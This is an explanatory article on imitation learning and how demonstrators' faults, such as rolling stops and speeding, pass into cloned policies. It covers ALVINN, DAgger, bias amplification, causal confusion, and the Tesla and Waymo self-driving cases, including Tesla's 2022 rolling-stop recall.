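# Imitation learning and the choice of which human behaviours machines should copy

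## What imitation learning is and where the choice of behaviour enters

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a computer system to act by giving it records of how someone else acted in similar situations. Engineers use it for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, and the first stage of training a language model such as ChatGPT is also a form of it. It suits tasks that people do well but find hard to put into rules. However, the records may include speeding, carelessness and prejudice, and a system that learns to match the records tends to pick up those habits along with the skill.

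In her October 2023 Financial Times column *Good robots must not be made to learn from bad human habits*, Gillian Tett described driving in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that halted at every stop sign and stayed below the speed limit. She had to do the same, which somewhat irritated her because, like most drivers, she sometimes skirted the rules. She asked whether machines should copy an idealised version of human conduct or the conduct of real drivers who creep through stop signs, and who should decide.

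Tett's two main cases were Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, and Tesla. Waymo had, roughly speaking, built its system on preset principles such as federal safety rules. Tesla had also begun with preset rules but then trained its system on video of human drivers, apparently some 10 million clips from cars already on the road. The contrast has since softened. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reported for the Wall Street Journal that Waymo's cars had started making illegal U-turns and accelerating hard when the light turns green.

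### The basic terms, at a stop sign

When a car approaches a stop sign at an empty crossroads, the situation, or state, consists of the car's speed, its distance from the line and whatever its cameras show of other traffic. The action is what the driver does next with the pedals and the wheel. A demonstration is a record of one such pair, and the demonstrator is the person who supplied it. A trajectory is a series of these pairs in order, such as from the first touch of the brake to the far side of the crossroads. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, define the terms in much the same way and add a variant in which the learner sees only the changing situations and must infer the actions, as it would from a roadside video.

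A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action or, more exactly, to a probability for each possible action. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside the network. The driver also has a policy, in the sense that she would respond in some way to any situation, but nobody can observe it directly, so the learner has only her demonstrations to learn from.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations. It treats what the demonstrator did in each situation as the right answer, and adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Suppose the data hold 100 nearly identical approaches to the stop sign, and the drivers stopped fully in 60 of them and rolled over the line at walking pace in the other 40. The calculation does not treat the rolling stops as mistakes, so a well-fitted clone will give them a probability of about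 0.4, which is their share of the records.

The field's vocabulary can hide the choice of which behaviour to copy. Most papers call the demonstrator an "expert", whoever or whatever it is. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), which applies behavioural cloning to job scheduling, the expert is a search program. Gavenski and colleagues prefer "teacher" because a teacher's information may or may not carry expert knowledge.

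Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error instead of from demonstrations. It needs a reward function, which defines what the system is to achieve by scoring outcomes or actions. For the stop sign, an engineer might take off 1 point for each second of delay, 10 for crossing the line without a full stop and 1,000 for a collision. The car then tries many approaches, normally in a simulator, and training shifts its policy towards those that score well. If a full stop adds four seconds and a rolling stop adds one, stopping loses 4 points and rolling loses 11, so the car learns to stop. If the engineer cuts the penalty for rolling from 10 points to 2, rolling loses only 3, and the same procedure produces a car that rolls.

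Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. If drivers roll through an empty crossroads but stop fully when another car is near, their behaviour would fit a heavy penalty for collisions, a small one for delay and almost none for breaking the rule. A car could then pursue that reward in its own way, perhaps better than the drivers did. Working out how well behaviour reveals the reward behind it is a separate and difficult problem.

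### ALVINN

Gavenski and colleagues trace behavioural cloning to Dean Pomerleau, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University on ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevy van. The first version, described in the 1989 paper *ALVINN*, learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than from a driver. Each picture was paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the road's centre seven metres ahead. The trained network steered the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. Pomerleau hoped to train it later on a real person's driving.

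Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that the neural network ALVINN could learn to drive in under five minutes from a human driver's responses. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the procedure. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while a computer shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels and fed it to the network. The network's 30 output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and it was trained to match the direction in which the person was steering at that moment. After about 50 rounds of this training, the van could drive itself at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed, on that road and on stretches it had never covered.

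A driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows how to return there after drifting. Pomerleau's software therefore added 14 shifted copies of each image, seven to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the steering direction for each. As a result, 14 of every 15 new training examples showed a manoeuvre that the driver had not performed.

Pomerleau also controlled which examples stayed in the training set of 200. Each round replaced 15 old examples with new ones. Ten of those discarded were the ones the network already handled best, because a long straight stretch would otherwise have displaced what it had learned about curves. The other five were chosen at random, to keep the driver's momentary steering errors from accumulating. Pomerleau wanted the van to keep to the centre of the road. He used the driver's behaviour as evidence of how to do that,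 and corrected or discarded it where it was poor evidence.

### Text as a record of behaviour

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and training raises the probability of the token the writer used. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows why this is behavioural cloning. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the action's only effect is to add that token to the text. Under these definitions, next-token prediction and behavioural cloning have equivalent training objectives. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) also treats next-token prediction as a special case of cloning, and compares the buildup of errors in generated text to a self-driving car slowly drifting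 off the road.

For a language model, the demonstrators are all the people whose writing is in the training data, and the behaviour they demonstrate is writing. This affects which habits the model can copy. Given the words "At the stop sign she", it will continue as driving manuals, novels, court reports and jokes do. She would stop in a manual but may not have stopped in a court report. The training text contains people's professed standards as well as their lapses, in whatever mixture was collected, whereas a car that learns from driving logs has only the driving to copy.

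Developers usually go on to supervised fine-tuning, which is the same kind of training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Both stages rely mainly on imitation, according to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

In *How common is imitation?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) argued that imitation was already a dominant way of training machines, though people in the field did not think of it as imitation. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and voice transcription systems copy transcribers. He named two exceptions, reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, which pursue an externally defined score. He considered both only partial exceptions, because rewards for particular behaviour were so hard to define that many researchers had become interested in imitation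 instead, and because a recent Go program had learned by copying experts.

Christiano conceded that imitation is not always a useful way to think about such training, and some examples support him. A system that learns to forecast rain from measured rainfall imitates nobody, and a system that learns to tell cats from dogs imitates people only in a weak sense, because nearly all labellers would give the same answer. His description fits best where the label is a judgement, such as whether a comment is offensive or an applicant is suitable, because much of what the system learns is then the labellers' habits.

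### What a copy might be a copy of

The instruction to "copy humans" is ambiguous. The driver at the empty crossroads rolls over the line at walking pace. She wants to get across soon and without a collision. If someone showed her a recording, or asked how her teenage son ought to drive, she might approve only of a full stop. A machine could copy what she does, pursue what she wants, or follow the standard she approves of, and in each case its makers could truthfully say that it had learned from her.

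Behavioural cloning copies what people do, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer their goals. To capture what people approve of, developers ask them to rate or compare a machine's actions and then train on their answers.

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and does exactly that. A copycat is appealing because it would never do anything its user would not do, which rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. Christiano objects that people and machines have different abilities, so an exact copy is often impossible, and the nearest available copy can be absurd.

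He gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the rest the pile collapses. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. A robot that stacks slowly never does what the person does, while one that always knocks the pile over does what the person does in 5% of trials. By several natural measures of similarity, then, the robot that always fails is the best mimic. Everyone wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and succeed, which the person never demonstrated.

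Something similar could happen at the stop sign. A driver leans forward to see past a parked van and then rolls on. A car with fixed cameras cannot lean, so it should stop and then edge out, but the recordings may contain no example of this. Christiano's fallback is to have the machine maximise either the value of outcomes, using inverse reinforcement learning, or a rater's score for its actions. The machine would then be guided by what people aim at or approve of rather than by what they do, though he expects maximisation to cause its own problems.

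Approval also depends on who is asked. The driver, her passenger, a pedestrian and a police officer may rate the same rolling stop differently. Tett's "idealised" conduct has the same ambiguity, since it could mean what people endorse on reflection or what the traffic code requires. These can differ, because many drivers would defend a rolling stop on an empty road.

*The big AI worry may not be that it betrays us*, an August 2026 opinion piece on the Irish news site The Journal, takes the darker view that a learning system absorbs the values people reveal in what they reward, not the ones they declare. The writer works in public procurement and regards decades of tender documents and award criteria as the most honest record a society keeps of what it values, and increasingly as training data. This seems about right for a system that clones such records, but it goes too far as a general law,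 because developers can select records in which people live up to their declared values, or train for those values afterwards.

### Where someone chooses

Several decisions lie between a human habit and the machine's copy of it. For a car that learns from drivers they are:

- whose driving to record, since taxi drivers, trained test drivers and the customers of one manufacturer may all treat a stop sign differently, as may drivers in different cities;
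- which records to keep, and how much weight each should have (the general name for this is curation);
- what the training loss favours, the loss being the number that training tries to make small. If it measures only the distance between the car's path and the driver's, a car that stops half a metre past the line has done almost perfectly;
- what aim to infer from the behaviour, if the system is to pursue an aim at all;
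- what to add afterwards, such as a reward for full stops or a fixed rule against crossing the line at speed.

Different people may make these decisions, and some will not notice they have made one. A team that keeps every record has still made a choice, because keeping everything gives the most weight to what the recorded drivers did most often.

Tesla's case shows how hard it can be to tell from outside which decision produced a habit. A company official told Elon Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, that the training videos came only "from humans when they handled a situation well", which meant that employees graded the clips and passed on the good ones. Tett set this beside reports that the cars were increasingly creeping across stop signs. Bad clips may have slipped past the graders, the graders may have thought a smooth, careful roll was good driving, or the habit may have come from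 some other part of the system. Tett does not settle the matter, but she points out that regulators can in theory examine preset rules, if they have access to the code, while even the engineers who built the system find it hard to predict the results of mimicking people.

The makers of the strongest language models now follow the imitation stage with a great deal of reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer and receives a reward if human raters prefer it, if a second model trained on their ratings scores it highly, or if an automatic check finds that a calculation or a piece of software is correct. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses this sequence mathematically. Such a model is no longer simply a copy of human text, but the reinforcement learning starts from that copy. The model's early attempts resemble things people have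 written, and the rewards make some of them more common and others rarer.

The name of a training method does not determine what a system copies. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model writes out a chain of reasoning before it predicts the next token of an existing text. It earns a reward if its prediction matches the actual token, and nothing otherwise. This is reinforcement learning, but the model is still trained to reproduce what the writer wrote. Similarly, a car trained by trial and error could learn to roll over the line at a stop sign if it were rewarded for matching the drivers in its data and those drivers did the same.

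## How a copied policy takes on its teachers' faults

A cloned policy can behave badly because its demonstrators did, or because the copying went wrong. A car that rolls through stop signs as its drivers did has inherited their fault, but if it wanders out of its lane, which none of them did, the fault comes from the learning. Closer copying would fix the wandering, but it would also make the car roll through stop signs more exactly as its drivers did.

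### The cloning loss

Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy π gives to action a in situation s. Behavioural cloning looks for the policy with the smallest value of

L(π) = the average of −log π(a|s) over all the demonstrations.

The term −log π(a|s) is 0 if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same loss for robots, with the robot's recent observations and task in place of s.

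Take one situation in which a share p of the drivers rolled over the line and the rest stopped, and let q be the policy's probability of rolling. The loss is then

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of the loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which equals zero only at q = p. The policy with the lowest loss therefore rolls exactly as often as the drivers did. The same holds for any number of possible actions, because the loss is the sum of a fixed part, which measures how varied the drivers' choices were, and a part that measures how far the policy's mixture of actions is from theirs. Training can reduce only the second part. Real situations never repeat exactly, so a network has to treat similar ones alike, which may blur the mixture.

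*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* extends the point from single actions to whole trajectories by showing that minimising this loss amounts to estimating how likely the demonstrator is to produce each possible trajectory. If the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, the mismatch between clone and demonstrator shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. The proof holds for any demonstrator, good or bad, so more data from the same drivers makes the clone match both their faults and their skill more closely.

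### Ninety rolling stops and ten full ones

Suppose 90 of 100 drivers roll over the line at a stop sign at 5 km/h, and the other 10 stop. Using natural logarithms, a policy that rolls with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.33, and one that rolls with probability 0.1 has a loss of 2.08. A policy that always stops has an infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to rolling, which 90 of the drivers did.

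The car's behaviour then depends on how it turns probabilities into an action. If it samples, drawing an action at random according to the probabilities, it rolls in about 90% of approaches. If it always takes the most likely action, it rolls every time and the full stops disappear, even though a tenth of the drivers made them and the network learned that share correctly. This is bias amplification in its simplest form. It needs only a bare majority, so with 51 rolling stops and 49 full ones, the car would still always roll. Researchers have also measured amplification of gender bias in trained models.

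The same rule can also remove a fault when most people behave well. If only 10 of the 100 drivers had rolled, a car that took the most likely action would always stop. The rule does harm when most people share the bad habit, because it favours whatever is common.

Developers often run language models at an intermediate setting, a reduced "temperature", which makes likely tokens even more likely. A temperature of one half squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01 before rescaling, so the policy rolls in about 99% of approaches.

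Many driving policies output a single number, such as a target speed, and are trained to reduce the squared difference between that number and the recorded one. In the example, the policy chooses the speed v that minimises 0.9(v − 5)² + 0.1v². The result is the average, 4.5 km/h, a speed nobody drove. The car still rolls instead of stopping, so the fault remains almost intact. In other situations the average is worse than anything in the data. If half the drivers pass a parked van on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the van.

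Averaging removes random errors but not shared ones. If drivers' speeds vary at random around a proper one, the variations cancel out, but if they all drive 10 km/h too fast, the average is also 10 km/h too fast. *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect in real data. A person drove an instrumented Toyota Prius naturally along 29 kilometres of highway-like road, and the engineers trained a planning network to minimise the squared difference between its path and the driver's. The network reproduced the driver's main pattern but not the quick, small adjustments. The engineers called this an "averaging effect" and attributed it to the loss function. The data came from a single driver, so the study does not show what happens when drivers disagree.

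### Cautious and aggressive drivers in one dataset

Datasets usually combine many drivers, often without a label for who was driving. On a slip road, for example, a cautious driver might brake and join behind a lorry, while an aggressive one might accelerate and join ahead of it. A car trained with squared error averages the two, so it holds its speed and runs alongside the lorry. If the car instead samples from the drivers' behaviour, it sometimes brakes and sometimes accelerates. Either manoeuvre is sound, but a car that samples afresh at every junction has no consistent style. With an even mixture of the two styles and ten junctions that give no clue to the driver's style, the car has only a 0.2% chance of making the same choice every time. Other road users would find it hard to predict, even though it copies the pooled data faithfully.

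Often the situation does give a clue. For any action a, the pooled policy is

P(a|s) = the sum over styles of P(style|s) × P(a|style, s).

The weight P(style|s) is each style's share of the records of situation s, which may differ greatly from its share of the whole dataset. Suppose cautious and aggressive drivers supply equal hours of driving, but aggressive drivers spend 18 minutes of each hour within a second of the car ahead and cautious drivers spend two. Aggressive drivers then supply 90% of the records of close following, so when the clone is close behind another car, it mostly does what they do there. Cautious drivers seldom follow that closely, so they provide few examples of how to back off. If the records were labelled by driving style, the network could learn the two policies separately and the developer could choose which one to use.

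Pooling also slows learning. To the learner, a group of unlabelled drivers looks much like one driver who acts partly at random. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* finds that, with n demonstrations, the shortfall in the clone's performance shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, but may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n if the demonstrator varies. Halving the shortfall then takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. The size of the 1/√n term depends on how much the varying choices affect the result, so mixing two styles that lead to equally good outcomes slows learning only a little.

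These calculations apply to a network that learns the mixture correctly, and real networks may not. Robot developers often use diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise and can in principle represent several distinct styles at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that such policies rarely show much of this variety in practice, and that the paper's own policies did not. A developer who wants to know whether the trained policy copies the ten drivers who stopped should run it many times and count how often it stops.

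### Adversarial imitation

Cloning pushes a policy to cover every recorded style, because giving zero probability to an action the drivers took makes the loss infinite. Other measures of the mismatch between the policy and the drivers penalise such omissions less. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two networks against each other, a discriminator and the policy. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the demonstrators' pairs of situation and action from the policy's. The policy acts in a simulator and earns a reward when the discriminator misclassifies its behaviour as theirs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as distribution matching, and also covers a generalised version in which the engineer can choose among several measures of mismatch.

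The original method uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can never exceed 0.69. In the stop-sign example, the divergence is 0 for a policy that rolls 90% of the time, 0.04 for one that always rolls and 0.53 for one that always stops. Perfect training would therefore still reproduce the drivers' mixture. But leaving out the drivers who stopped raises the divergence very little, and if the policy is too simple to reproduce every driving style, or training the two networks against each other is unstable, the policy may copy only a few styles.

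That is not a reliable way to get rid of bad habits, because the policy is penalised least for dropping the rare style, and in this example the rare drivers are the ones who obeyed the law. The discriminator detects behaviour that is unusual among the demonstrators, so it rates a full stop as slightly less likely to have come from one of them.

### Drift into unfamiliar situations

During adversarial training, the policy acts for itself, so it also learns from the results of its own actions. A policy trained only by cloning does not, so once a car strays slightly from where its drivers kept it, it is more likely to make another mistake and stray further. Pomerleau therefore had to add shifted images to ALVINN's training data to teach it how to recover.

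Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved earlier. Let ε be the probability that the clone chooses a wrong action in a situation the demonstrator typically encounters, and let T be the number of decisions in a run. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the clone's total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT². A mistake at step t may spoil all the T − t remaining steps, so the possible damage, summed over every step, grows with the square of T.

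A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds, so T is 100. If it errs once in 10,000 decisions and mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, it would make 0.01 of them on average in that time, but the bound allows an extra cost of 1. Over 20 seconds, the figures are 0.02 and 4. The damage does grow this fast in some tasks, but the bound describes the worst case. A car that can easily steer back to the middle of its lane does much better.

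Acerbo and colleagues rebuilt a stretch of their recorded highway drive in a simulator and let a policy trained by ordinary behavioural cloning take over. The car drifted out of its lane after a few seconds. They had removed all lane changes from the recordings, so the policy could not have learned from the driver to leave its lane.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is called DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

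1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again on everything and repeat.

One test of DAgger used a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space so that a badly steered kart falls off. A person demonstrated the steering. More laps of ordinary demonstrations did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off.

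In their second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a near-optimal planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Its clone often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. Again, more demonstrations did not help, but DAgger did, because it added the clone's own failures to the training data.

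More recent work separates the benefit of relevant data from that of more data. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares two sets of 26,373 labelled examples for training a robot to fetch objects from a jumble. The robot succeeded in 66.7% of trials when the examples came from situations the teacher had reached, and in 87.8% when they included situations the learner had reached. Training on 111,555 examples from the teacher's runs gave a success rate of only 78.8%.

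DAgger is awkward to use with people. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the machine's actions and the person's makes the system oscillate, making it hard for the person to give useful corrections. One variant lets the person decide when to take over and when to hand back control. Acerbo and colleagues considered DAgger impossible with their human driver. They also decided against artificial recovery examples like Pomerleau's, because these might contaminate the driving pattern they wanted to learn. Instead they added penalties to the loss for leaving the lane or getting too close to the car ahead. The car then stayed in its lane in the rebuilt drive.

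DAgger does little to correct inherited faults, because it collects its labels from the same people who gave the original demonstrations. A driver who rolls through stop signs will probably do so again if she provides the labels by taking the wheel. If she labels pictures at a desk, she may instead choose the action she approves of, and the dataset will then mix what she does with what she thinks she should do.

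### How far the errors really grow

For years, researchers took the εT² bound as a reason to prefer methods such as DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* revised that view in 2024 by comparing whole trajectories instead of counting errors step by step. Suppose the demonstrator and the clone each act predictably. They pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whichever of them is in control. Each run that contains a disagreement can lose at most R, the largest total reward available. The clone's shortfall is then at most a constant times R × log(number of candidate policies)/n, and the length of the run does not appear in this bound.

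The older bound remains correct when only a policy's step-by-step error rate is known. The newer result applies to policies trained with the logarithmic loss, and assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy and uses the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, asking the demonstrator for corrections brings no general advantage. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

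A later paper, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, shows that errors again grow with the number of steps if the network cannot represent the demonstrator's policy. The growth is at least proportional to the number of steps for any training objective that adds up losses step by step, even one that uses corrections from the demonstrator.

Steering presents a further difficulty because it is continuous, so a clone will never choose exactly the same angle as a driver, though it can choose exactly the same word as a writer. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the errors of a smooth, predictable clone can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the demonstrator is also smooth and predictable and the machine naturally damps small disturbances. In their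 simulation of a deliberately difficult case, doing nothing gave larger errors at first but ended up better than every learned policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reconciles the findings by explaining that errors compound fairly mildly when there is a fixed list of possible actions, but that the guarantees for that case do not suit continuous control. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent the problem, as can more complex policies, such as those that plan several actions at a time. The walking robot in the 2024 tests also had continuous actions and showed no such growth, so exponential errors are possible but should not be expected in every car.

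Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find another benefit of asking the demonstrator about situations the learner itself reaches. The learner can then succeed if it can represent how good each action is, even if it cannot represent everything the demonstrator does, so it does not need to copy quirks that make no difference to the result. In their experiments, the gains were largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

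### When a learner can outdo a faulty teacher

The results so far compare a clone with its demonstrator, faults included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ask when a learner can match how the demonstrator would act without those faults. They model the demonstrator as following a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step, and otherwise drawing an action from some distribution of errors.

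When a learner has only recorded trajectories, the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if it knows how common the errors are and what they look like. One likely reason is that long runs without errors are rare. If a demonstrator makes an error at 5% of steps, only about 0.6% of his 100-step runs are error-free, so the records hardly ever show the last steps of such a run. If the learner can ask for advice in the situations it reaches itself, the amount of data grows only with the square of the task's length. The researchers trained language models on arithmetic problems with an unreliable teacher and found that asking for advice in this way worked much better than cloning.

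The learner usually does not know the pattern of errors. For that case, Sriraman and colleagues assume that the good policy always takes the same action in a given situation, and that no single wrong action makes up more than a share ρ of the errors. Their guarantee then requires η(1 + ρ) to be less than 1. This condition ensures that the right action remains more common than any single wrong one, because the right action has a probability of at least 1 − η and each wrong action has at most ηρ.

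If the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong actions, ρ is 0.1 and the demonstrator could err in up to 90% of cases. If everyone makes the same mistake, ρ is 1 and the errors must stay below 50%. The drivers at the stop sign make the same mistake 90% of the time, which gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, far above the limit of 1. Someone who sees only their actions cannot tell that the full stop was right. For the same reason, a model trained on a large body of text can more easily learn to avoid typing errors than a prejudice that most of the writers shared.

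### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also predict the demonstrator's actions well for the wrong reason. In 2019 Pim de Haan and colleagues called this causal confusion. Suppose the camera's view includes a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. In the records, the lamp predicts braking better than the presence of a pedestrian does, so a network may learn to brake when the lamp is on. A network that has learned this will not start braking when it drives by itself, because the lamp lights up only when the network brakes.

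The driver's previous action can mislead a policy in the same way. If a ten-second approach has 100 frames and the driver's foot changes pedals twice, a policy that repeats the previous action is right in 98 frames. It is wrong in the two frames that matter, when the pedal changes, so a car that is already moving will never start to brake. The high average accuracy hides this failure, and more recordings of the same kind would not reveal it, because the cue and the action always appear together in them. Covering the lamp would reveal it, as would letting the car drive and asking the driver what they would do.

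Restricting a policy to the current view to shield it from misleading cues can also remove information it needs, because people react to what they saw a moment ago. Lazzati and colleagues examined human demonstrations of 90 simulated robot tasks and found that the view from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current view did. Policies that used such delayed views also completed more tasks than policies that used only the latest one. Useful earlier views may still contain misleading cues, so engineers have to test which cues the policy relies on.

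### Telling an inherited fault from the learner's own

Suppose testers find that a car rolls through every stop sign. They can start by counting how many demonstrators did the same in similar situations. If 90 in 100 did, the car inherited the habit, and it probably rolls through every time, rather than 90% of the time, because it always picks the most likely action. The testers can check this by making it sample from its learned probabilities instead. If only two in 100 demonstrators rolled through, the habit came mainly from the learning process, and the testers might check whether the car relied on a misleading cue or averaged two different behaviours.

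Testers can then show the policy recorded situations without letting it drive. An inherited fault should appear straight away, because the human drivers showed it in those situations. Drift appears only after the car has been acting for itself for a while. Testers can also stop the car where it went wrong and ask the drivers what they would do there. If they would act differently from the car, that suggests the fault arose in the learner, and if they would do the same, that suggests the learner copied it from them.

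Some trouble comes from neither the teacher nor the copying. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) point out that outside disturbances and an inaccurate model of the machine can carry even a perfect imitator into unfamiliar situations. A crosswind or worn tyres could do this to a car. Having the demonstrator drive the same car in the same conditions would help to identify such cases.

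Collecting more data is a poor test of whether a policy inherited a fault from its teachers. An inherited fault will persist, but other faults can persist too. The kart that fell off its track did not improve with more laps of data, even though its fault did not come from its teacher.

The usual measure of progress is also unreliable. Developers hold back some of the demonstrations and check how well the policy predicts them. *Physical AI* warns that a good score on this check does not guarantee success at the task, and recommends full runs as well. Full runs will reveal a car that leaves its lane, but they may not reveal an inherited fault. A car that rolls through an empty crossroads without stopping still completes its journey, slightly sooner than one that stops. The prediction check is worse, because the drivers in the held-back demonstrations also roll through, so a policy that does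 the same scores best. Testers need a standard from outside the data, such as the traffic code, to count the roll as a fault.

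## Which human driving habits appear in automated cars

Automated cars on public roads have sped, rolled through stop signs and crossed lane markings, as human drivers do. There are three ways a car can come to break a rule like this. Its engineers may have programmed it to allow the violation under set conditions. It may have learned the habit from recordings of human drivers. Or it may be adjusting to the cars around it at that moment (run-time conformity).

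An automated car might drive at 60 km/h where the limit is 50 for several reasons. If its software permits 20% over the limit, it will also speed on an empty road, and an engineer can stop this by changing one number. If it learned the speed from human drivers, it will probably also speed on an empty road, but no single number in the network controls the habit, so engineers must change the training or impose a cap from outside. If it is keeping pace with other cars, it will slow to 50 when they do. These causes can mix. For example, drivers keep pace with each other, so a network trained on recordings of their driving may learn to do the same. The car may also have misread the sign as 60, which a bystander could not distinguish from a bad habit.

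### A rolling stop written into the software

Tesla's rolling stop is the clearest case of a programmed permission. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. In October 2020 Tesla sent a limited group of early users an update that let FSD roll through some stop signs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filled in for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, gives seven conditions that all had to hold:

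- the driver had switched the function on in the FSD settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h);
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- it had a good enough view on the approach;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

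If any condition failed, the car stopped fully. Otherwise it crossed at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph.

The list resembles the reasoning of a careful driver who rolls through stop signs. Bindley spoke to Drossler, a San Francisco business owner who admits to "California rolling stops" but says she makes them only when it is safe. Tesla's engineers had in effect copied that habit by hand and kept the part they thought defensible. Plain behavioural cloning would also have copied drivers who rolled past a waiting pedestrian.

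NHTSA discussed the function with Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022, and Tesla decided on a recall on 20 January. The recall covered 53,822 cars, but none had to visit a garage, because the habit was a programmed function that Tesla could easily switch off with a software update.

Musk defended the function, writing that there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and went on only if the view was clear, Rappler reported. According to the recall report, the function allowed nearly three times that speed and raised the chance of a collision, although Tesla knew of no crash or injury from it in its 15 months of use. That record is weak evidence of safety, since the function worked only at slow, quiet junctions, where serious crashes would be rare anyway.

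### Training on graded clips

At the end of 2022 Tesla was working on a planner that learned from drivers. Isaacson's biography of Musk describes the project in the chapter *Cars that learn from humans*. The planner's neural network chose a path based on what people had done in thousands of similar situations, whereas the older software followed hundreds of thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Tett gives a figure of 10 million video clips, but the chapter gives it as 10 million frames.

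Many of the labellers who graded the videos worked in Buffalo, New York, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The chapter mentions no separate check that the driver had obeyed the law. Few passengers would deduct a star for rolling slowly across an empty junction, and a labeller can spot a near miss on video more easily than an extra 5 km/h. The grading probably removed dangerous and clumsy driving, but it may have removed far fewer of the violations that most people regard as normal.

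Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, presented some rule-breaking to Musk as an advantage. In his demonstration, the car steered around bins, fallen cones and debris on the road, crossing the lane lines where necessary. Most people would want a car to do that. But the network has to learn from examples when crossing a line is sensible, and it may get this wrong on a road with no debris.

Human habits could also enter the system through drivers' reactions to the car. Musk made the number of miles between interventions the team's main measure of progress. When drivers repeatedly took over in the same kind of situation, engineers changed the rules or the network to prevent further takeovers. On a test drive in April 2023, Musk pressed the accelerator because he thought the car was yielding too much at a four-way stop. If enough owners did the same and Tesla counted it as an intervention,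 the measure would favour a pushier car, even if every clip in the training data showed a patient driver.

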